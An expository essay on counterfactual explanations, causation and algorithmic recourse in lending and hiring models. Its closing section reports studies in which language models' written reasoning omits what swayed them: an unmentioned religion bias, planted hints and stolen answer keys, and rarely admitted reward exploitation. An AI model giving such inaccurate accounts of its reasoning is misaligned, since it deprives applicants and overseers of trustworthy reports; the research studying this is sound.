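Baron gives examples of counterfactual dependence without causation. If a diamond's molecules had not formed a tight lattice, the diamond would not have been hard. But the lattice doesn't cause the hardness, because being hard consists in having molecules arranged like that. Similarly, if you hadn't written an "a", you wouldn't have written "party", but writing the "a" is part of writing the word, not a cause of it. Lewis knew about such cases and restricted his counterfactual theory of causation to separate events and a particular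 measure of similarity between worlds, but Baron reports that most philosophers think the theory still fails.

Baron therefore uses Woodward's definition from the first section, under which X is a direct cause of Y only if some intervention on X changes Y while everything else stays fixed. The definition applies to a chosen set of variables, which must be separate enough that someone could set each one regardless of the others' values. A bank balance and the bank's decision meet this condition, because a manager could override the decision whatever the balance. Writing the letter "a" and writing the word "party" don't meet it, because nobody can write the word without the letter.

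An intervention must set X from outside, affect Y only through X, and leave Y's other causes unchanged. A pay rise is not an intervention on the applicant's balance, because it also affects her score through her salary. Typing a different balance into the bank's model meets all three conditions.

Under Woodward's definition, a feature is a cause if any possible value of it would change the decision, however far that value is from the actual one. A balance of 30,000 would change the decision for our applicant, and so would a salary of 100,000, so both features are causes of the refusal. Her middle name is not a cause, because the formula ignores it. If a form asked for both monthly and yearly salary, changing only one would make little sense, and Baron would treat the two entries as a single variable.

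### What a counterfactual guarantees

Baron asks whether counterfactual explanations can offer either of two guarantees. Basic causal certification guarantees that an explanation contains true information about what caused the output. Complete causal certification guarantees that the explanation includes every cause.

A counterfactual that changes one feature and reverses the decision meets Woodward's definition directly, but many counterfactuals change several features, sometimes more than twenty. In one of Baron's examples, a bank refuses a loan to Sara, who is single and earns 60,000. The bank would have approved the loan if she had earned 4,000 more and been married. Baron treats income and marital status as one variable whose values are pairs. Intervening on this variable changes the decision, so the pair is a cause, and he calls each feature part of that cause. We can group any set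 of features this way, so he concludes that every counterfactual reveals a cause or part of one and that the method passes basic certification.

His definition of part of a cause is too broad, though. He counts a feature as part of a cause if it is not a cause alone but is one in combination with others. For example, the counterfactual "a balance of 30,000 and a different middle name" reverses the refusal, but a different middle name alone does not. The middle name would therefore count as part of a cause, even though it had nothing to do with the decision.

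We can exclude unnecessary changes by counting a change only if undoing any part of it would bring the refusal back. The nearest counterfactual meets this condition automatically, because if it included an unnecessary change, undoing that change would give a counterfactual nearer to the original case.

It also makes the complete guarantee impossible. On the first pair of scales used earlier, a balance of 30,000 is at a distance of 0.5 and a salary of 100,000 is at 1.25. A search for the nearest counterfactual returns only the balance, so an applicant who infers the causes from it will miss her salary. Baron's general proof works the same way. If changes to two features would each reverse the decision and one change is nearer, the explanation omits the other. Asking for several diverse counterfactuals makes such gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

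A bank can use its choice of distance metric to hide a cause of its decisions. Baron imagines an applicant, Alex, who suspects that the bank refused him because of his race. The bank has designed its metric so that any counterfactual that changes race is further away than one that changes something else. Race therefore never appears in the bank's explanations, however much the model relies on it, even though every explanation is true.

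A bank could end up with such a metric unintentionally. If more than half of its applicants belong to one racial group, a yes-or-no variable for membership in that group has a median absolute deviation of zero, and Wachter and colleagues' distance formula would divide by zero. Someone then has to choose the scale by hand, and if they make the distance between groups large enough, race will never appear in the explanations.

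Some rules about which changes a counterfactual may propose explicitly exclude race. Chou and colleagues write that a good counterfactual should never change race or gender, because a statement such as "if you were a man, then you would be granted a loan" would reveal a bias in the explanation. But the bias would be in the model, and the rule would remove a true statement about what caused the decision. This is a strange recommendation from a review that asks for causal explanations.

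### Why contesting a decision takes a complete list

Race can contribute to a refusal even if changing it alone would not reverse the decision. Suppose the bank subtracts 2,000 points from the score of every applicant from a certain minority, which lowers our applicant's score to −27,000. Changing only her race would raise it to −25,000, and she would still be refused. But if she had 30,000 in the bank, she would score −2,000 and be refused, while someone outside the minority with the same figures would score zero and get the loan. Her race is therefore part of a cause of her refusal, and her balance is the other part.

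The bank would tell her that she needed a balance of 30,400, a counterfactual at a distance of 0.54. A counterfactual that also changed her race would need a balance of only 30,000, at a distance of 0.5 plus whatever the metric adds for race. If the metric adds more than 0.04, the first counterfactual is closer, and she won't learn that race affected the decision.

This is why Baron thinks contesting a decision requires complete certification. Challenging one can be expensive, and the applicant can't judge whether her complaint is worth pursuing without knowing what the bank's list leaves out.

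Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first contains the causes of the decision. To make it, someone takes each input and each group of inputs and tries possible values until the decision changes or no values remain. For our applicant at the biased bank, the only causes on this list would be salary, balance, and race combined with either of them. The second list contains ordinary counterfactuals, chosen for being near and practical. People need both lists because some causes are useless as advice. For example, Sara's debt of 200,000 might affect the decision only if it fell to zero.

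We can derive the first list for our bank by hand because its formula is simple. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups of inputs to test, each with many combinations of values, and Baron says researchers have yet to show that testing them all is feasible. He suggests putting the results in a searchable database so that nobody has to read all of them. Alex could then look up race.

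Even a complete list of counterfactual explanations would cover only the model's inputs. A bank that used applicants' addresses as a substitute for their race could truthfully report that address caused a loan refusal and race did not. Detecting this discrimination requires knowing how race and address are related in the world.

### Causes without the equation behind them

A person could know every cause of a decision without knowing how any of them affects it. In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) accept that counterfactuals identify some causes, but call them shallow explanations at best. In their example, a bank turns down Mr Jones, whose income is 32,000, and tells him that 35,000 would have been enough. Every extra dollar might count in his favour, or his income might have no effect until it reaches exactly 35,000. An income of 34,000 might be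 enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. The counterfactual is true in all these cases, so he can't use it to tell them apart. White and d'Avila Garcez ask the reader to imagine physicists who listed such instances without looking for the equations behind them.

We can judge counterfactual explanations by Woodward's theory of explanation, which requires more than his definition of a cause. To explain why a variable Y has its value, we need the actual value of another variable X and a true or nearly true generalisation that relates X to Y. The generalisation must also correctly predict what Y would become under some intervention that changes X.

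The last condition excludes some generalisations that are true but explain nothing. For example, every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy. From this we can deduce that a particular man who takes them won't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because stopping them would make no difference.

White and d'Avila Garcez recommend methods that provide an equation as well as counterfactuals, such as their own, CLEAR. It fits an equation to the model's behaviour around one case, finds counterfactuals by running the model, and reports how well the equation predicts them. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year. Changing the person's marital status to married raised the network's output to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, an error of 0.04.

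The equation covers more cases than a counterfactual, but it is only approximately true, not exactly true like the counterfactual. It may also be too complicated for most customers. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest that a bank could give a customer a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals. That is not much more than the explanations they criticise, although the bank would also have an equation that an expert could ask to see.

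Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, also holds that an explanation is a generalisation that shows what would happen in other cases. An explanation is deeper if it is more accurate, covers more cases or uses more abstract variables. For our applicant, "at a salary of 75,000, the bank lends to anyone with a balance of 30,000 or more" is a narrow generalisation, and the bank's formula is a deeper one. To be accurate, a generalisation must also hold in cases that nobody has tried yet, which is where the salary-only rule failed.

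How general an explanation needs to be depends on what people want to do with it. One counterfactual is enough to show that a wrong balance in the bank's records caused a refusal, but an applicant who plans to save also needs to know that any balance above the stated amount would be enough. To predict what the bank will do with other people's applications, she needs something close to the whole formula.

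### When the explanation has to guide action

Someone who wants to act on an explanation may also need to know about causes in the world. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations that guide action. Explanations that guide action require a causal model of the target system, which is the part of the world that the machine-learning model describes.

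Beckers adds to the loan example that customers with more than a million in savings take out a safety deposit box, and that all of them qualify for loans. A second model, trained to predict the bank's decisions, could learn to predict a loan for anyone with a box. The box would then be a cause of that model's output, and "with a safety deposit box, you would have got the loan" would be a true counterfactual. It would be absurd advice for our applicant, because the bank bases its decisions on savings, not boxes. Studying the second model alone would not reveal the problem.

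A counterfactual can also mislead people who act on it if it leaves out what it assumes about other factors. A salary of 85,000 would get our applicant the loan only if her savings rose too, and even then she would only just qualify. If she heard that the new salary was enough and spent 1,000 of her savings, the bank would refuse her again.

Beckers therefore wants a counterfactual explanation to specify which variables it holds fixed and which ones nobody should interfere with. In this case, the explanation would hold fixed the part of her balance that doesn't depend on salary and warn her not to interfere with her savings. Beckers proves that these complications disappear if none of the inputs causes another, since holding the other inputs fixed then gives the same answer as letting them respond. Many methods assume that the inputs don't affect each other, but this is rarely true.

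Beckers's and Baron's views are compatible, because Beckers accepts that changing some inputs while holding the rest fixed can explain a model, and Baron limits his claims to causes of the output. The criticism by Chou and colleagues is justified when a bank offers a counterfactual as advice, but much less so when the bank offers it as an explanation of its own decision.

### Whether a mathematical function has causes

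Some philosophers object to calling even the inputs causes. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, points out that a trained model approximates a mathematical function, and that software is an abstract specification that different machines can run. Electrical signals on a chip cause other signals, but people who ask about a model's output usually want to understand the function rather than the chip, and an abstract function, strictly speaking, has no causes.

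In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez also treats models as abstract structures, more like laws of nature than events. He argues that theories of scientific explanation don't apply to them and would rather call the field "understandable AI". Part of his argument is that nobody can check the weights inside a deep network, so nobody can know whether an explanation based on them is true. The applicant may be unable to check the weights, but the bank can inspect them.

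Buijsman keeps most of Woodward's framework but replaces causation with counterfactual dependence. Changing a model's input still meets the conditions for an intervention if we delete the word "cause" from them. But causes explain their effects and not the other way round, while mathematical dependence can run in both directions. A counterfactual search starts from the output we want and computes the nearest input that produces it, so "If the bank had granted the loan, her balance would have been 30,000" could seem as good an explanation as the reverse. Buijsman answers that any machine running the model must have the inputs before it can compute the output, and that changing the output by hand would leave the inputs unchanged.

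This answer relies on the fact that the machines running the model contain causes. For our applicant, the disagreement is mostly about words, because a real computer processed her application and the bank refused her. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* also favours causal language, but argues for it differently. It says we can't explain a black-box model by giving its reasons, because the model has no recognisable concerns or beliefs, and that causal explanations are more appropriate.

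An example from Beckers shows a case where the difference between a function and the process that computes it matters. Billy and Cindy screen job applications, and either can reject a candidate. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. Billy rejects a religious candidate. Had the candidate not been religious, Cindy would have rejected them instead. The outcome is the same whatever the value of the religion input, so Woodward's definition, applied only to the input and the output, would not count religion as a cause, even though Billy rejected this candidate for being religious.

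We can find this cause only by examining the steps between input and output. If we hold fixed that Cindy did not object and then change the candidate's religion, Billy no longer objects either, and the candidate gets the job. A company that rejected every application unread would produce the same output for every input without discriminating against anyone's religion, so we could not distinguish the two companies by only changing inputs and comparing outputs.

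## From explanation to action: recourse and the causal structure of the world

Our applicant now knows that a balance of 30,000 or a salary of 100,000 would have changed the bank's decision. She still has to work out what to do, because she can change those numbers only through her actions. She can ask for a raise, take a second job, spend less or borrow from her brother, and any of these may change more than one of the numbers the bank uses. Recourse means the actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one.

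### The cheapest change a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search for recourse into an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(a; x) over all a in A(x), subject to f(x + a) = +1

Here x is the person's application, a is a list of changes to it, and f returns +1 for a loan and −1 for a refusal. A(x) contains only the changes this person could make. For example, nobody can get younger, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The cost replaces the distance in Wachter and colleagues' search. One version measures it in population percentiles and increases it near the top, so moving an income from the 90th to the 95th percentile has a higher cost than moving it from the 50th to the 55th.

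Because the method covers only linear models and a grid of possible values, a standard solver can either find the easiest suitable change or prove that none exists. In the experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. An ordinary counterfactual search may find nothing even when a suitable change exists.

A lender can use such proofs to audit a model before deploying it. With data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained several models that differed in how strongly the training favoured short formulas. The differences in training hardly affected accuracy, but with the strongest setting some customers had no recourse at all. For the typical customer who still had recourse, the smallest possible change grew from 20 to 39 percentiles in some feature. The cause was an input that recorded whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo.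 A lender could ask instead whether the person had defaulted recently.

Training data mattered even more in another audit. The typical young adult had to move some feature by 66 percentiles to get credit under a model trained without anyone younger than 35, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

### What the formulation assumes

Karimi and colleagues find two assumptions in this approach. The first is that if a person makes the changes that separate her application from the counterfactual one, she will end up with exactly the counterfactual application. The second is that a larger distance between the two always means more effort. Both are reasonable if the features don't affect one another, but salary and savings do.

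They prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is certain to produce the application it describes only if the features the person changes have no effect on the other features. The balance has no effect on salary, so saving 5,000 has the predicted result. Salary does affect the balance. If our applicant raises her salary to 100,000, as in the other counterfactual, her balance will rise to 32,500 and her score to 37,500, far above the threshold. She will get the loan, but a much smaller raise would have been enough.

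Side effects can also cancel the benefit. In a second example, a team wants to increase the yield of its rice paddy, and a model predicts yield from temperature, sunlight, water and other conditions. A counterfactual might recommend a higher site, but air gets about one degree colder for every 100 metres of altitude. Suppose the predicted yield rises by one unit per 100 metres and by one unit per degree. Moving the paddy up by 100 metres then adds one unit through altitude and removes one through cooling, so the yield stays the same. The team could keep the temperature constant with a greenhouse, but the counterfactual didn't include the cost of building one.

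### Minimal interventions

Karimi and colleagues therefore search among actions instead of altered applications:

minimise cost(A; x) over all feasible actions A, subject to f(x_A) = +1

Here x_A is the application the person would have after taking action A, including side effects. The result is called recourse through minimal interventions. Computing x_A takes the three steps from the first section, where U, the part of the applicant's balance that her salary doesn't explain, came to 2,500. We can use the same steps to find the smallest sufficient raise, r. If U stays the same, the raise brings her balance to 25,000 + 0.3r and her score to −25,000 + r + 5 × 0.3r = −25,000 + 2.5r.

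The score reaches zero at r = 10,000, which increases her balance by 3,000 to 28,000. The counterfactual raise was 25,000 because it was calculated as if each extra dollar of salary added one point to the score instead of two and a half.

Whether she should try for the raise or save 5,000 depends on how much effort each would take. If we measure effort with the median absolute deviations used earlier (20,000 for salary and 10,000 for balance), the two options tie at 0.5, because she only has to bring about the raise, not the savings that follow from it. Karimi and colleagues divide changes by each feature's range in their simulated data, and on that scale saving 5,000 takes about twice as much effort as the raise. Neither scale measures how hard a raise would be for her to get, so the objection Barocas and colleagues made to distance metrics applies to these estimates too.

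It's also debatable whether the extra 3,000 in savings adds no burden, since she has to go without something to save it. Later methods keep this convention. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes CARMA, a system that uses neural networks to suggest actions and counts only the changes a person actively makes as a burden.

An action can either replace a feature's usual causes or add to them. Suppose our applicant gets a raise of 5,000 and her aunt gives her 2,500. She will presumably keep saving part of her salary, so her balance rises by 1,500 + 2,500 to 29,000, and her score is 80,000 + 145,000 − 225,000 = 0. Modelling the gift as do(balance = 27,500) would cut the link between salary and savings and leave out the 1,500. The greenhouse, by contrast, does replace the effect of altitude on temperature. Karimi and colleagues leave this choice to people who know what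 the features mean. They also allow for features, such as a credit score, that nobody can change directly but that respond to other changes.

They tested the approach on German credit data. One applicant, a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow 1,938 dollars over 24 months, counted as a bad risk. The counterfactual was the same application at the age of 38. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask for 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, acting on the counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than the minimal interventions with one type of model and 65% more with another.

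These reductions in effort depend on the equations being right, and Karimi and colleagues estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data. If the equations are right, the minimal intervention can never take more effort than acting on the counterfactual, because the search for the easiest action also considers that one. The experiment therefore shows how large the reductions could be, but not that a real applicant who followed the advice would get the loan.

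### When the equations are uncertain

Even a modest error in the equations can make the advice useless. If people save 20% of their salary instead of the 30% the equations assume, our applicant's U is 10,000, and a salary of 85,000 gives her a balance of 27,000. Her score is then −5,000, so the bank refuses her again after she has worked for the raise.

More data may not fix this. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. To adapt their proof to the loan, suppose that U is spread symmetrically around zero, and compare two worlds. In one, a person's U stays the same at every salary. In the other, it changes sign once the salary reaches 80,000, so that people who saved more than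 average on a low salary save less than average on a high one. Balances have the same spread at each salary in both worlds, so nobody could tell the worlds apart using the bank's records or a randomised experiment on salaries. But in the second world, our applicant's balance at a salary of 85,000 would be 25,500 − 2,500 = 23,000, and her score would still be −25,000.

To distinguish the two worlds, someone would have to observe the same person at both salaries. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) points out that recourse may allow this, because a lender can see the same applicant before and after she acts. But her circumstances may have changed in the meantime. If a parent has fallen ill since her first application, her U is no longer 2,500.

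Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose two methods for people who know the causal graph but not the equations, again assuming no hidden common causes. One method assumes that unobserved influences enter each equation as an added, normally distributed term. It averages over many equations that fit the data, and recommends an action only if the expected output clears the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

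The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It averages an action's effect over people who share all the features that the action can't influence. A raise can influence both features in the loan example, so this method would average over everybody. If U averages zero, the average person needs a salary of 90,000, since 90,000 + 5 × 27,000 = 225,000. The method would therefore recommend a raise of 15,000 to our applicant, which is 5,000 more than she needs, because it ignores how thrifty she is. Someone with a negative U would need more than 90,000, so this method also needs a safety margin.

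In a simulation of loan applications with seven features and a linear lending model, advice based on a single set of fitted linear equations worked for only 19% of people. Averaging over many equations raised this to 100%, at an average cost of 18.0, compared with 15.8 for advice based on the true equations. The group-based method worked for 93% or 94%, depending on the implementation, at a cost of 22 to 24. When the lender used a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), advice based on the fitted linear equations worked for 94%, so the benefit of the more cautious methods depends on the lender's model.

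The simulations gave every method the correct causal graph. When only part of the graph is known, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest recommending only actions whose effects can still be worked out, or calculating upper and lower limits for the effects. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) tries to handle cases where the graph itself is in doubt.

### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

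Ustun and colleagues present a list of recommended changes for a 28-year-old credit applicant that includes increasing the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The solver looks for the easiest way to change the decision, so it would not have included this unless the model counted a late payment in the applicant's favour. Following the list may well have led the model to accept the applicant, but paying late would not have made them a more reliable borrower.

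König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's prediction changes, from improvement, where the real outcome changes too. Gaming is acceptance without improvement. In their example, a hospital admits visitors without a test certificate only if a model predicts that they are unlikely to have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is as infectious as before. Our applicant could game the bank's model by borrowing 5,000 from her brother on the day she applies. Her balance would be 30,000 and the bank would grant the loan, though she would be less able to repay it because she would owe her brother as well.

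Causal recourse, the name König and colleagues give to Karimi and colleagues' approach, doesn't rule this out. It takes account of how the features affect one another, but repayment doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation. The three approaches have different objectives:

| Approach | What it minimises | Condition | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Distance from the person's application | The model accepts the altered application | None |
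| Causal recourse | Cost of the action | The model probably accepts the person after the action and its side effects | How the features affect one another |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Cost of the action | The person probably qualifies in reality after the action | How the features and the real outcome affect one another |

Improvement-focused recourse requires P(Y_after = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ γ, where Y_after is the real outcome after action a and γ is a confidence level the user chooses. The method recommends changing only causes of the outcome, because changing anything else would take effort without improving the outcome.

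This condition doesn't mention the model's decision, so a person might improve and still get a refusal. König and colleagues show that this is unlikely if the model still predicts accurately after people act. Suppose an action gives people a 95% chance of qualifying, and the model accepts anyone whose predicted chance is above 50%. If the model is accurate, its predictions for these people average 0.95. Nobody's prediction can exceed 1, and those it refuses have at most 0.5. If η is the share it accepts, the average can be at most η + 0.5 × (1 − η), so η must be at least 0.9. For a general threshold t,

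η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

When the advice rests on group averages, the best ordinary model is accurate enough, provided there are no hidden common causes and the new applications resemble some in the training data. When the advice uses an individual's own U, the guarantee requires a model that also takes the person's earlier application into account.

König and colleagues compared the approaches on four simulated datasets, some of them modelled on real applications. In three of them, gaming was possible and took little effort, and counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to almost no improvement. In one of these, about hiring programmers, both approaches recommended that every rejected applicant tidy up their profile on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, for example by adding more commits (recorded changes to code). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a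 degree or gaining experience. In the fourth dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. Causal recourse still led to improvement only about half the time, because it was set to reach a predicted chance of just 50%.

Wachter and colleagues propose that a lender should have to honour its explanations. König and colleagues write that such a promise is "a binding commitment to misclassification" if the recommended action doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay. A promise limited to actions that do costs the lender much less, because most of the people it has to accept will repay.

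But improvement-focused advice also requires the most causal knowledge. For our applicant, we would need to know what makes people repay loans. Saving 5,000 is an improvement if savings protect borrowers against bad months, but not if a large balance is only a sign that someone is careful with money.

### Advice that defeats itself

Gaming may also stop working once many people do it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, consider a company that invites programmers to interviews if they have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub. It can advise rejected applicants to get the degree or to make regular commits. Applicants learn something by getting the degree, but they can use software to make daily commits without learning anything. If many of them do this, GitHub activity will no longer indicate skill. The company's next model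 will then no longer use it, and applicants who followed the advice to make commits will be rejected again.

They call advice performatively valid if everyone the original model would accept is still accepted by the best possible model trained on any mixture of old applicants and applicants who followed the advice. This is guaranteed if, once we know a person's new features, knowing which action they took doesn't help predict whether they are qualified. Assuming no hidden common causes, they prove that this condition can fail in only two ways. Either the advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity that results from skill, or such an effect influenced who received the advice or what it told them to do.

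Their example shows how good advice can fail for the second reason. Half of all applicants have a degree. Applicants also differ in their talent for working independently, which the company can't see and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those without a degree are qualified if their talent exceeds 0.55, and those with one if it exceeds 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the rest only the qualified are. At first, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, which is enough for an invitation. The model rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have a talent of 0.55 or less.

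Suppose they all get a degree. Only those with a talent between 0.45 and 0.55, about 18% of the group, are now qualified. If the group makes up a fifth of the data for the next model, the share of qualified people among those with a degree falls to about 43%, and the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one and never received advice. The degree did help some of the rejected applicants, but GitHub activity had selected a group with less talent, and the new model can't distinguish them from other people with a degree.

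König, Fokkema and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough for improvement-focused recourse, which leaves effects alone, to remain valid. The first is that the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before the second decision. Talent doesn't meet this condition, but the weather's influence on a patient's mood might. The second is that these influences stay the same and a person's features reveal as much about the influences after the action as before. Many common equations meet this condition, including linear ones in which the unobserved influences are added on. The degree example fails it because GitHub activity reveals talent only among people without a degree.

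Their experiments used five kinds of simulated equations and a college admissions dataset, each with one cause and one effect of the outcome. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changing the effect. In one simulation, this made applicants with given features 70 to 100 percentage points less likely to be qualified. In the admissions data, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed such advice by nearly 80 points. With improvement-focused recourse, the acceptance rate stayed the same in all six settings. The researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the results show how badly advice can fail when gaming is easier than improving, but not how often gaming is easier.

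In the earlier experiments on improvement-focused recourse, the researchers retrained models on the original data alone. The retrained models had similar accuracy but often rejected people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. They rejected hardly any of those who had improved.

### Choosing the model and the advice together

A lender could also change its model so that gaming raises scores less. In the hospital example, the hospital could give less weight to symptoms, but its predictions would get worse because symptoms are a good sign of infection. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study a lender that accounts for people's reactions when choosing its model. The lender publishes a linear score, everyone takes the action that raises their score most after subtracting the action's cost, and the lender retrains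 on the resulting data. It repeats this until the model is stable, meaning that retraining returns the same weights.

If costs grow with the square of the change, the best action is

a* = (κ/2) × C⁻¹ × G × w

Here w holds the score's weights, C the cost of changing each feature, and κ how easy it is to act overall. G adds up the direct and indirect effects of each feature on the others. The bank's weights are 1 for salary and 5 for the balance, and multiplying by G turns them into 2.5 and 5, because each dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to the balance. If the cost of changing one feature doesn't depend on changes to the other, people will try for a raise two and a half times as large as they would if none of it went into savings.

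Avasarala and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if κ is small enough, and that this model is close to the best one available. For the two datasets they used, the proof requires κ to be below about 10⁻⁸, a far stricter limit than necessary. In their experiments, retraining settled at every value they tried on credit card data from Taiwan. On simulated loan data, it settled at small values but kept changing when κ was 5 or more. The stable models also had lower prediction error than models that ignored people's reactions, and this advantage grew with κ.

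According to the paper's abstract, accounting for causes also reduces the incentive to game. The experiments don't test this directly, because they measure prediction error and which features people change, but not how many of the changes are gaming. The "repayment" scores also came from formulas or a fitted model, so nobody observed whether real borrowers became better at repaying.

### The cost to applicants

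Improvement usually takes more effort than gaming, as König and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper. Earning a degree takes years, for example, while software can fill a GitHub profile in an afternoon. It's fair to object that a company that recommends only the degree makes applicants do the extra work needed to keep its model accurate.

Gaming the model works only for a while. The first few applicants who pad their GitHub profiles get interviews, but later ones may not, and nobody can tell in advance which group they will be in. Gaming also hurts self-taught programmers whose GitHub activity is genuine, because the next model will give it no weight. With loans, gaming can hurt even the applicants who succeed, since a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off than if the bank had refused her.

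This answer assumes that the lender or employer is predicting something it has a right to care about. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. The answer also doesn't help people who can't afford the degree, for whom advice focused on improvement may amount to being told to give up. It doesn't help people who want to contest the decision either. If a model refuses people entry to an event partly because of their country of origin, advising them to get vaccinated would hide that, so König and colleagues recommend providing counterfactual explanations as well.

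The rule against changing effects is also too strict for people who already qualify. A skilled programmer who has kept her code private could publish it, which would change her GitHub profile without making her more skilled. This would make the profile more accurate, so it isn't gaming. Our applicant might likewise have 5,000 in an account at another bank. Moving the money would raise her score to zero without making her more likely to repay, but the original refusal would have rested on incomplete information. The bank can't tell this transfer from a loan from her brother by looking only at the balance, so it would have to ask where the money came from.

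## Explanations of language models: stated reasons and internal interventions

The bank could also have a language model, a large network trained to continue text, make the whole decision and prompt it for reasons. Earlier models needed a separate procedure to explain their decisions, but a language model can generate its own explanation, which might be that the applicant's savings were too low for her income.

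A language model's explanation of its decision will be fluent whether or not it is true. The model writes reasons as it writes everything else, by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Nothing in this process checks the reasons against the computation that led to the decision. Reasons written after the decision can't have caused it. But many models now write out their reasoning first, in a chain of thought, and then compute the answer from both the question and the reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore be a cause of the answer, though it may leave out other causes.

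### Testing a stated reason

We can test the model's stated reasons by changing its input. If it cites the applicant's savings, we can vary the balance in her file and keep everything else the same. If no balance changes the decision, her savings were not a cause of the output in Woodward's sense. If changing something the model did not cite reverses the decision, the stated reasons left out a cause.

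*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied the second test to seven language models that decided on loans, job interviews and university admissions. Another language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one factor. A factor counted as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

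Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning never cited religion. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejected version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approved one. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In the hiring task, several models favoured women, or people whose names suggested they were Black, by about three to five points.

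These average effects are small, and religion probably made no difference to most applications. But an applicant who read only her own rejection couldn't tell whether religion had affected it, because the reasoning about debt would look equally sensible either way. The method also finds only the factors that are tested, which must first be suggested by a person or generated by a model.

### Planted hints

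Researchers can introduce a factor themselves rather than guess which ones matter. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, took this approach. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes that study and repeats the test on other models.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
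3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Both studies used six kinds of hint, including ones that attributed the answer to an expert, to the model itself in an earlier conversation, or to an answer key obtained without permission. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved these rates only modestly before levelling off. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

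Young tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions, using hints to influence their answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was lowest when the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and highest when it was a stolen answer key (79.4%).

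DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the judge, another language model, applied a broader standard of acknowledgment. On the same 10,276 cases, a second way of judging gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The score depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so comparing percentages across studies means little.

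People who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the bank's model behaved like this, our applicant might never see the only passage mentioning what had decided her case.

Newer models often work as agents that look things up in emails, files and databases, so the factor that sways them may not be in the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2. They planted signs of a user's political or other preferences, then asked for advice on a question such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in the result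 of a search the model had apparently run. Some stated the preference outright, while others were raw material, such as emails, that the model had to infer it from.

A stricter test required the reasoning to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models stated this intention less often when the preference came from a search result than when the identical text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the intention less often when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between search results and user messages by at most 7 points.

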